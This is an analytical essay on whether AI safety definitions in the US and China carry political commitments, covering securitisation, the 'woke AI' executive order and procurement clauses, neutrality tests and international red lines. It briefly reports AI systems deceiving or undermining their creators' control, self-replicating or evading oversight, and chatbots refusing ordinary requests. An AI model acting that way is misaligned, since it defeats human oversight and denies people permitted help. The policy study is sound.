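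On his blog, DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu wrote the most personal of the Chinese attacks. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu foresees either communism, with plenty for all, or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second outcome, and he compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

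The comparison is grotesque, but it rests on a serious argument that whoever keeps the best models closed decides who benefits from them. Liu Shengyu's remedy is cheap, open AI for everyone, which is also his employer's strategy. This has its own risk, because criminals can retrain open models, as China's own governance framework warns. The post also unintentionally supports the other side, because its author broke off his description of communism out of worry that the censors would block it.

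Zhang reports overwhelming support for the post on Chinese technology forums, where one commenter called Anthropic "techno-fascist". She thinks many Chinese readers misjudge Amodei's motives. When she told a Chinese acquaintance that Amodei just believes in liberal democracy and in the power of AI, the acquaintance thought this was too simple to be the full explanation.

These Chinese critics argue that American safety policy serves American power, but none of them adds that China's own definition of AI safety is political. The symmetry claim includes both points, and the second comes mainly from scholars.

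### How a subject becomes a security threat

Liu Shaoshan's remark about "strategic infrastructure" resembles an established theory in international relations. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody persuades others to treat it as one. They called this process *securitisation*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the theory to AI in the United States. It works in four steps:

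1. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or an expert commission, announces a grave danger.
2. The speaker names something valuable whose survival is at stake. This is usually the state, but it can be humanity.
3. An audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts or rejects the claim.
4. If the audience accepts it, the speaker gains support for exceptional measures, such as secrecy or powers that people would normally refuse to grant.

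In the United States, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in its 2024 report a programme to speed up the development of AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

A Chinese example appeared the day after Amodei's essay, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on six risks of AI. He put political security first, according to *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. He warned that "hostile forces" were using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, and that this threatened China's political system and ideology. Cowhig's English summary on a translation blog, *2026* (2026), lists the Communist Party's governing position among the things at risk. Chen proposed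 a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

| Step | The American commission | Chen Yixin |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A body that advises Congress on China | The minister of state security |
| What is at stake | American national security | China's political system and ideology, as well as its infrastructure and secrets |
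| Audience | Congress | Readers of a magazine on internet policy |
| Measure | A crash programme to build more powerful AI | A national system for controlling AI risks |

The two texts follow the same steps, and both treat the state as what needs saving. The American measure is the more exceptional one. Chen asks for something closer to routine administration, perhaps because a government that already censors the internet needs no emergency to justify censorship.

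Chen also uses the critics' argument. His fourth risk is that certain countries restrict other countries' access to technology in the name of "safeguarding national security". He is accusing those countries of securitising AI, though he does so too in the same article. Zeng had already argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that China's central government was securitising AI to mobilise local officials, companies and the public, and that worries about regime security made this easier.

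The theory therefore supports a limited comparison, that officials in both countries present AI as a matter of national survival. It cannot show that their fears are equally justified, because it covers how people present a danger and not whether the danger is real. Chen's second risk is that new American models make cyberattacks much easier. He gives Claude Mythos as an example, and Anthropic would probably agree.

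Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also found that American texts differ widely. They coded 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and separated the language of *threat*, which points to an enemy, from the language of *risk*, which calls for continuing precautions. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, another advisory body, mentioned China 696 times. That count depends on the report's length, but the shares of coded passages on each topic also differ between texts. Militarisation accounted for 10.67 percent of the coded passages in the commission's report and 1.60 percent in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Regulation accounted for 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order.

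So a critic who treats the commission as representative of Western AI safety is quoting selectively. The scientists' statements in the sample were mostly about risks to humanity as a whole. Even a measure that a government adopts for selfish reasons can protect people in other countries. If the United States required developers to prevent their models from helping with biological weapons, people in China would be safer too.

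### "AI nationalism" in the US Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for political assumptions in what American lawmakers and witnesses said at six hearings on AI oversight. A Senate subcommittee held the hearings in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, and they produced 15 hours of recorded testimony.

Leach listed the witnesses and their affiliations, then sorted statements of one to six lines into themes and wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI she found in them. Three themes stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building a technology that promotes the nation's values and interests. She calls the third *AI nationalism*.

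Senator Chris Coons expressed this view most clearly. He said the Chinese wanted AI to "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party", and he wanted to promote AI that strengthened open markets, open societies and democracy. In both cases, the goal is AI that supports a particular political system. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted to balance concerns about national security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead".

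Two of Leach's other examples are weaker. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules that would govern particular uses of AI without hindering innovation, and Sam Altman asked Congress to spare small companies and open-source researchers. Neither passage mentions a foreign country or American values. Leach reads them as appeals to an American ideal of enterprise, but a European business lobby could have said the same things.

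The study shows that the theme exists but not how common it is, because Leach quotes representative passages without counting them. Her finding that industry shapes lawmakers' assumptions is less surprising because she was looking for ways it does so. The industry's share of the witnesses is uncertain because Leach gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another, and her own list has more than 16. None of the passages she quotes at length on nationalism comes from the second hearing, where Amodei testified alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

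Dally's remark also makes it harder to use the study to support the symmetry claim. He weighs America's lead against protection from abuse, so he treats nationalism as competing with safety. The symmetry claim requires nationalism to be part of the definition of safety. Coons comes closer to defining safety that way.

### What official texts put next to "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They measured which words appeared within 15 words of "safety", or of *anquan* in Chinese, more often than chance would predict. On their scale, 0 means no association and 1 means two words always occur together.

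| Texts | Closest word | Score | Next closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.517 | Security |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | Reliability |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | Evaluation or testing |

This seems to be evidence against the symmetry claim. If American officials defined safety as protection for a bloc, one would expect "safety" to appear near words such as "allies" or "leadership". Instead it appears among engineering terms, although "freedom" ranks fifth. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for fundamentally different things.

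The American result is based on far too little data to support that conclusion. The method slides a 15-word window along the text one word at a time, so a single use of a word normally falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows in the American texts, so the top score probably comes from one use of the word. The Chinese score for "stability" seems to come from about nine uses, and "rights and interests" is close behind it. Only the European link with health is based on many cases.

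Translation also complicates the comparison. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, the Chinese results include national security, while the American ones cover "safety" alone. A fairer test would include both English words, and might well show more geopolitics in the American texts.

### Critics from the Global Majority

Okolo (2025) argues in *A new writing series* that the usual Western idea of AI safety mainly serves technology institutions and rich countries, and that it favours speculation about the future over harms people already suffer. The piece introduces commentaries for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, on AI safety in the *Global Majority*, her term for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia and Oceania.

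Okolo's best evidence is that developers often measure their models with English-language benchmarks that assume knowledge of American law, history and culture. Some report scores on the American bar exam as a sign of ability. Okolo proposes adding tests such as the West African school-leaving exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. Other contributors to the series discuss Southeast Asia's small role in international talks on safety, African dependence on models built elsewhere, and what one of them sees as colonial assumptions about AI safety in Oceania.

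This is a good criticism of how Western institutions study safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but grants it in Quechua is unsafe by any definition, and a developer who tests only in English will miss the problem. But the partiality Okolo describes favours people with money and a widely spoken language rather than a bloc of states, and the Chinese government could show it as easily as the American one. She says AI also does disproportionate harm to Black, Indigenous and disabled people in rich Western countries, and she wants more transparency about the AI systems that China exports.

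*AI Safety on the Chopping Block*, published by ORF Middle East, the regional branch of an Indian think tank, comes closer to a complaint about geopolitics. It describes Britain and the United States as moving from safety towards security, and links the change in regulation to US-China rivalry.

### Are the two sides equally partial?

This evidence shows that influential people in both countries want AI to serve their own state. Under the symmetry claim, the political commitments are also of the same kind. Whether they are depends on how firmly each one binds developers and whom it protects.

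Much of the critics' evidence about the West consists of speeches, essays and advisory reports, which don't oblige companies to do anything. The Chinese standard, by contrast, requires companies to test their models for answers that incite subversion. American export controls are binding, but they govern who may buy chips and don't define which answers are unsafe.

The main reply to the symmetry claim is that, although both commitments are political, protecting citizens' power to remove their government is different from protecting the government itself. When Coons asks for AI that strengthens democracy, he is defending a procedure that voters could use to remove him from office. The Chinese clause on subversion keeps the same party in power by protecting it from anyone who would replace it.

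I find no answer to this in the Chinese replies, which never mention it.

 

The reply works less well for texts that defend America's lead rather than democracy itself. The Straits Times reported that President Trump dismissed calls to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Foreigners cannot vote out an American winner as Americans can, and the difference between the American and Chinese systems may look smaller from abroad. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a citizen of neither country asked why he should prefer an all-powerful American AI to a Chinese one.

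Several people answered him by pointing to America's courts, free press and elections, which might expose reckless decisions or stop someone from using AI to seize power, and to its larger community of safety researchers. One added that American policy can change every few years, while the Party may keep the same policy for longer. These advantages are real for outsiders but indirect, because they depend on Americans caring what happens to foreigners.

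Many of those who make the symmetry claim have interests of their own. The commerce ministry wants Chinese companies to have chips, Liu Shengyu works for one of Anthropic's competitors, and Global Times belongs to the state whose rules are in question. How much these interests matter depends on whether readers can check the claim. Xiang's motives are irrelevant to his argument because anyone can check it by reading Amodei's essay. The ministry's interests do matter to its statement that American companies distilled many Chinese models, because the spokesperson named no companies and readers have to take the statement on trust.

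The same rule applies to Amodei. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't refute his case for export controls, just as China's interest in buying chips doesn't refute the case against them. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, records a similar complaint that talk of an AI cold war promotes commercial interests, as well as the criticism that it exaggerates China's abilities. The second criticism is weaker now that Chinese models trail American ones by only months.

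### The autocracies that go unnamed

Defenders of the symmetry claim reply to the point about elections that if the West objected to autocracy, it would also object to friendly autocracies, which it rarely names in its documents.

The documents mostly support this. The commission that mentioned China 696 times was writing about a rival, and Coons and Gupta spoke only of China. Amodei does acknowledge other autocracies in his September essay, where he calls China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". That phrase also offers the defence that China gets the attention because it is the only autocracy close to the frontier.

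The defence is reasonable if the danger is that an autocracy will overtake the United States, but it fails if the danger is repression, because a police force does not need the world's best model to watch its own citizens. *Securitising AI* (Seloom, 2025) examines how Gulf monarchies combine modernisation through AI with the protection of their regimes, including through predictive policing and biometric surveillance in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Washington treats these countries as partners. *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes political and civil freedoms as largely missing across the Arab world.

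American technology has helped these governments build their industries. Gulf AI strategy has relied on early access to American chips, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute. In May 2025 OpenAI chose the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, as the first partner in its "democratic AI" programme. *Silicon Sandstorms*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the Trump administration's approach to AI governance as transactional and says many Gulf governments would rather balance between the United States and China than choose one.

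Critics of Western safety policy can overlook the same governments. Okolo cites the safety framework of G42, an Emirati company, as a sign of progress outside the West, but does not mention how the United Arab Emirates is governed.

The rejoinder is therefore stronger against American practice than against some Western texts. The conditions for joining Amodei's proposed coalition would apply to the United Arab Emirates as much as to China, and so would ASPI's test of protection from state abuse. US chip policy has instead distinguished partners from rivals, and some of the partners are autocracies.

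## The view that AI safety carried progressive politics

American conservatives accuse Western AI safety of serving their political opponents at home, while Chinese critics accuse it of serving a foreign power. The conservatives argue that "safety" and "responsible AI" became technical names for contested positions on race, gender, speech and misinformation, and that developers built those positions into products that everyone uses. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration began writing its own rules.

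### The charge in the administration's words

The fullest statement of this view is Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as an ideology that, in AI, includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's outputs, building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex. At the signing, Trump said Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

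The order gives three examples without naming the models. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The first example is the most convincing. It evidently refers to Google's Gemini. Google suspended the feature in February 2024 and admitted it had made mistakes. People of any politics can see that the pictures were historically inaccurate, and users had not asked for the changes. The third example is weaker, because chatbots give strange answers to contrived dilemmas on many subjects.

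Broader evidence also suggests that models lean left. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) cites a study that gave political quizzes to many models and found their answers generally left-libertarian. In another experiment, from early 2024, conversations with several models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. Stray cautions that such a shift does not prove bias, since people may have heard a good argument. Neither result shows that safety work caused the lean, which could have come from the models' training text.

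The order never uses the word "safety". It objects to DEI in the name of accuracy and calls it "an existential threat to reliable AI", which applies the language of securitisation to a domestic opponent. The link with safety comes from two other texts.

One is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on the same day (archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In it, the administration tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. This instruction and another, to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, both appear under a heading about protecting "Free Speech and American Values", so the administration asked on the same page for AI free of ideology and for AI with American values.

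The other is a June 2025 statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, made when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made the disguise charge explicitly, saying that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

### What the earlier documents contained

Wang observed that "safety" in Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, seemed to include everything from civil rights and disruption at work to biosecurity. Two days after Biden signed it, Vice President Kamala Harris defined safety just as broadly. She wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities and the most vulnerable (quoted in Brian Chen, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, 2023). Conservatives are right that the word had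 come to cover much of the Democratic agenda.

Critics who say that AI safety carried progressive politics have a weaker case when they say that anyone hid this. Harris was speaking in public, and Biden's order put equity and civil rights in a separate section from safety and security. The safety section dealt mainly with testing and reporting on the most powerful models. It singled out models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that could evade human control. Trump repealed both sections, although he could have removed only the one on equity.

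NIST's framework, which dates from January 2023, makes a similar separation. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. "Safe" is one of them and concerns danger to life, health, property and the environment, while fairness is another. The three subjects that the Action Plan wants to remove do appear in NIST's work, but they are not equally political:

- **DEI.** The framework asks organisations to give priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. This is a position on a contested question, and a bank could test a lending model thoroughly without adopting it.
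- **Climate change.** The framework asks organisations to assess and document the environmental impact of training and running models. Measuring electricity use does not commit anyone to a climate policy.
- **Misinformation.** This features mainly in a companion document on generative AI from July 2024, which lists 12 risks. A forged notice that changes the date of an election is misinformation by anyone's standard, whereas an unpopular opinion about a vaccine may not be. Conservatives fear officials who cannot tell the two apart, but deleting the word drops the forged notice too.

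The Action Plan set no deadline for these changes, and it is unclear whether NIST has made them.

Chen, policy director at the research group Data & Society, criticised the same broad definition from the left. He thought Biden was politically smart to group rival camps under the term "safe AI", but he feared that this would reduce demands for workers' power and limits on surveillance to a routine of audits and reports. As a precedent, he cited President Truman's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans facing mob violence, which, according to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, ended up modernising the police instead of ending the violence. If Chen is right, progressives gained less from the word "safety" than conservatives suppose.

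### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Lutnick's charge of censorship does not fit what the American institute tested. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart tested whether one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. CAISI continued that kind of work, with instructions to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems. The new name reflected a change in the government's attitude towards regulation more than a change in which catastrophes it feared.

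Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change in February 2025, and his department said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. When the government set up the institute in 2023, it had included biased outputs among the societal harms the institute would evaluate.

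Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. This is consistent with the announcement only if bias had been a small part of that work, in which case the change was largely one of presentation. Kyle belonged to a Labour government, so hostility to progressive politics is an unlikely motive. He more likely wanted to get on with the new administration in Washington, though he may also have sincerely thought that a technical institute should leave arguments about speech to others.

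### From executive order to contract

The "woke AI" order applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and only when federal agencies buy them. An agency may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

1. **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
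2. **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned this into instructions for agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees executive branch spending. Every seller must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can request more, including the hidden instructions a developer gives the model and the results of tests using matched political questions. They can also ask about changes the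 developer made to comply with any government other than the federal one, which would include the European Union and American states. The memo exempts national-security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 trying to write the principles into a contract clause, and the wording changed considerably during that time.

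| Text | Ideology named | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | DEI | Follow both principles, and pay to remove the model if the agency ends the contract because the seller failed to comply |
| Vought's memo, December 2025 | None | Supply documents that let the agency judge compliance |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | DEI | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance |
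| GSA draft, June 2026 | None | Ensure compliance |
| GSA clause, in force from 19 October 2026 | None | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty |

The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft was stricter than the March one, even though it no longer mentioned DEI. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that seriously objected to the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version drops most references to the principles, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. It also limits what a seller pays for removing a model to 25 percent of the affected order, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).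 But the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah", which became the title of Will (2026). She thought the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

The order is still in effect. In May, the Energy Department's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) gave contracting officers instructions on the principles. On 20 October, the day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language to enforce the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The GSA clause temporarily departs from the agency's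 regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Vought's memo will expire in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

Trump changed the vocabulary again in September 2026, when he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Read literally, the order would require CAISI to be renamed again. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

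### Is a neutrality rule a political test?

Critics reply that a government applies its own political test when it decides which views count as ideological and buys only from companies that avoid them. A Brookings commentary raised the question of what being free of DEI means in practice, and expressed the hope that it did not mean algorithms had to favour discrimination. The order partly answers this by counting discrimination by race or sex as a form of DEI. It does not specify whether a chatbot may explain what systemic racism is, as long as it does not assume that systemic racism exists.

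Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised the same problem with the GSA clause. She told Will that testing models for bias is reasonable, but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worried that officials could label something ideological and then refuse to work with the company that produced it.

Defenders can reasonably point to the text of the order, which tells the government to be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. A company that dislikes the principles can still sell to everyone else. A government that answers citizens' questions with a chatbot has a legitimate interest in what the chatbot says, since taxpayers of all parties pay for it. Sellers can meet the duty to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or test results. The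 second principle is therefore partly a rule against hiding such judgements, and the undisclosed changes to the Vikings would have broken it.

This answer does not resolve the problem with the words "such as DEI". A general rule against ideology would not need an example, and sellers can infer from a single example which side the buyer is on. Like China's clause on subversion, the July 2025 order contains a political commitment, since it favours one side in an American dispute. It declares the commitment in its title but calls the principle "ideological neutrality". Conservatives accused the safety institutes of doing something similar. The later texts leave the example out, which makes them fairer if officials enforce them evenly.

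Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that they do not. A coalition that included her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, had promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. A neutral official would presumably want to investigate, but the administration continued to expand Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people.

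The case is suggestive but not conclusive. Hickok was writing in March 2026, only two weeks after the deadline for agencies to update their policies, and Vought had asked them in his memo to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, at 42 cents per agency. The existing contract could explain why officials did not cancel Grok, but not why they gave it more users. Hickok also makes the more general point that sellers mostly evaluate their own models, so outsiders can do little to check whether the government treats left-leaning and right-leaning models alike.

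The American rules are much looser than the Chinese standard. A Chinese provider of public chatbots must avoid the listed political content whether or not the government is a customer. An American company can publish a chatbot that promotes or mocks DEI and lose only federal sales. Those sales may still matter, because a developer would rather train one model for everybody than a separate one for the federal government.

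### Neutrality as equal approval

McSherry's objection would be much weaker if someone could define neutrality in a way that both parties could check. Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, rejects two simpler ideas before proposing a definition he calls *maximum equal approval*. A model trained to have no effect on anyone's opinions would have to hide good arguments, or even lie. A model that kept to "objective" facts could still mislead by choosing which facts to mention, so the order's first principle cannot guarantee its second.

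His test is a survey. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a controversy and ask whether it fairly represents their view among others. They do not ask whether people agree with it. The best answer meets two conditions:

1. As many people as possible on each side approve.
2. The same percentage approves on each side.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether voters should have to show photo identification, and researchers test four answers. The percentages here are invented.

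| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A. Argues for the requirement | 85% | 20% |
| B. Calls the question complicated and stops | 30% | 30% |
| C. Gives the main arguments on both sides | 60% | 60% |
| D. Gives the same arguments with better evidence | 70% | 64% |

Answer A fails the second condition. B meets it but does badly on the first, so C beats B. Both sides like D better than C, but a strict reading of the second condition rules D out because of a six-point gap. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, and on that reading D wins, since at least 64 percent of each side approves of it. The method would work better if it maximised the lower of the two approval figures, or at least ignored small gaps.

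The idea comes from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe disputes so that all the main participants accept the description of their own views. Stray illustrates it with three answers a small language model gave when asked whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. He expects the one that lays out arguments on both sides to do best, but he did not survey anyone. He also warns that people in a bitter dispute tend to see even careful reporting as hostile, so the best possible answer might satisfy only 20 percent of each side. With enough survey data, developers could train a model to predict approval instead of asking people every time.

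This is more precise than anything in the federal rules, and it favours no party in advance. A Chinese provider could hardly apply it to a question about Taiwan, because an answer that seemed fair to supporters of independence would probably count as undermining national unity.

Someone still has to decide which groups to survey. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and he thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. He admits that choosing them is perhaps the hardest part, and that an adversary could make a fringe opinion look popular. The method can also conflict with accuracy. Stray expects people who value evidence to reject an answer that leaves it out, but on climate change a large group may approve only of an answer that treats well-established findings as doubtful. An official would then have to choose between the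 order's two principles, which a survey can't settle.

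## The view that catastrophe prevention can be kept apart from politics

Stray's survey is a tool for questions that divide people. Another approach is to leave those questions out of AI safety. *Catastrophe-only safety* limits the definition to very large harms that nearly every government wants to avoid. Its supporters usually mean weapons that could kill great numbers of people, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI.

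People who hold this view believe that governments with opposed political systems already agree that AI safety includes preventing catastrophes, and that each can apply its own political requirements domestically. China could continue testing chatbots for subversive answers, and the United States could continue refusing to buy "woke" ones, while experts from both countries worked out how to prevent any chatbot from providing recipes for nerve agents.

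### Scientists from both sides

The best-known advocates are the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At their second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It contains five prohibitions:

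1. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
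5. None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it would cross the other four lines.

The red lines don't depend on a view about elections or race. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, whose chatbot told Colville that Taiwan had no democratization process. He could presumably accept the red lines without changing the chatbot's answers about Taiwan, which is the kind of separation that supporters of catastrophe-only safety want. The scientists also met senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

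In Venice that September, the group called AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to set it apart as an area for academic and technical cooperation. In Shanghai in July 2025, it warned about deceptive AI, saying that some systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them and had shown a tendency to do so. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls the result the "Shanghai Consensus". The fifth meeting was at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, as reported in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). There the scientists asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat.

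More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and researchers from a Chinese state institute also took part, but the list of contributors includes nobody from the US government. The document describes some safety research as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that rivals lose little by sharing it. Its example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety.

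The third main document, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), is a review of the scientific evidence, commissioned by the countries at the first AI summit. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its contents.

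These documents are less independent of one another than they look. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and the Consensus takes many of its research proposals from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Contributors in Singapore also spoke for themselves, not their employers. It is still remarkable that people from Huawei and Anthropic could agree on a research agenda in a year when their governments were quarrelling over chips and distillation.

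Only the Beijing red lines deal strictly with catastrophes. The Singapore contributors list child sexual abuse images, and chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs, alongside biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report has a category for systemic risks that includes effects on jobs and human autonomy, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. There is good evidence for a shared core, but the Singapore contributors and Bengio's team don't treat it as the whole of AI safety. To stay apart from politics, a definition of AI safety would only have to leave out political commitments. It could still include protecting children from abuse, which favours no state or party.

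### What governments have signed

Texts endorsed by governments are a harder test of this view than statements by scientists, who can agree on much that their governments will not. The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, led to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The second produced a declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers, both included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) and the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) followed.

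| Text | Signatories | Democracy | Human rights | Sovereignty | Catastrophic risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No | Yes | No | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Yes | Yes | No | None |
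| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | No | Yes | No | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK | No | Yes | No | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK, China, Russia and Iran | Only as wide access to AI | No | Yes | None |

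New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration later, and the number of countries and organisations that had joined the New Delhi Declaration had risen to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The phrase "democratic values" appears in only one of the five texts, the Seoul Declaration, which has the fewest signatories. The next day, ministers from a wider group of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, signed a statement without the phrase. Their statement is the most specific of the five about catastrophe. It describes a model that could help non-state actors obtain biological weapons, and one that might deceive its overseers or copy itself without permission. This supports the view that political language can be removed without weakening the content on catastrophe. But the evidence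 is limited, because both texts came from the same summit and the leaders may have left the details to their ministers.

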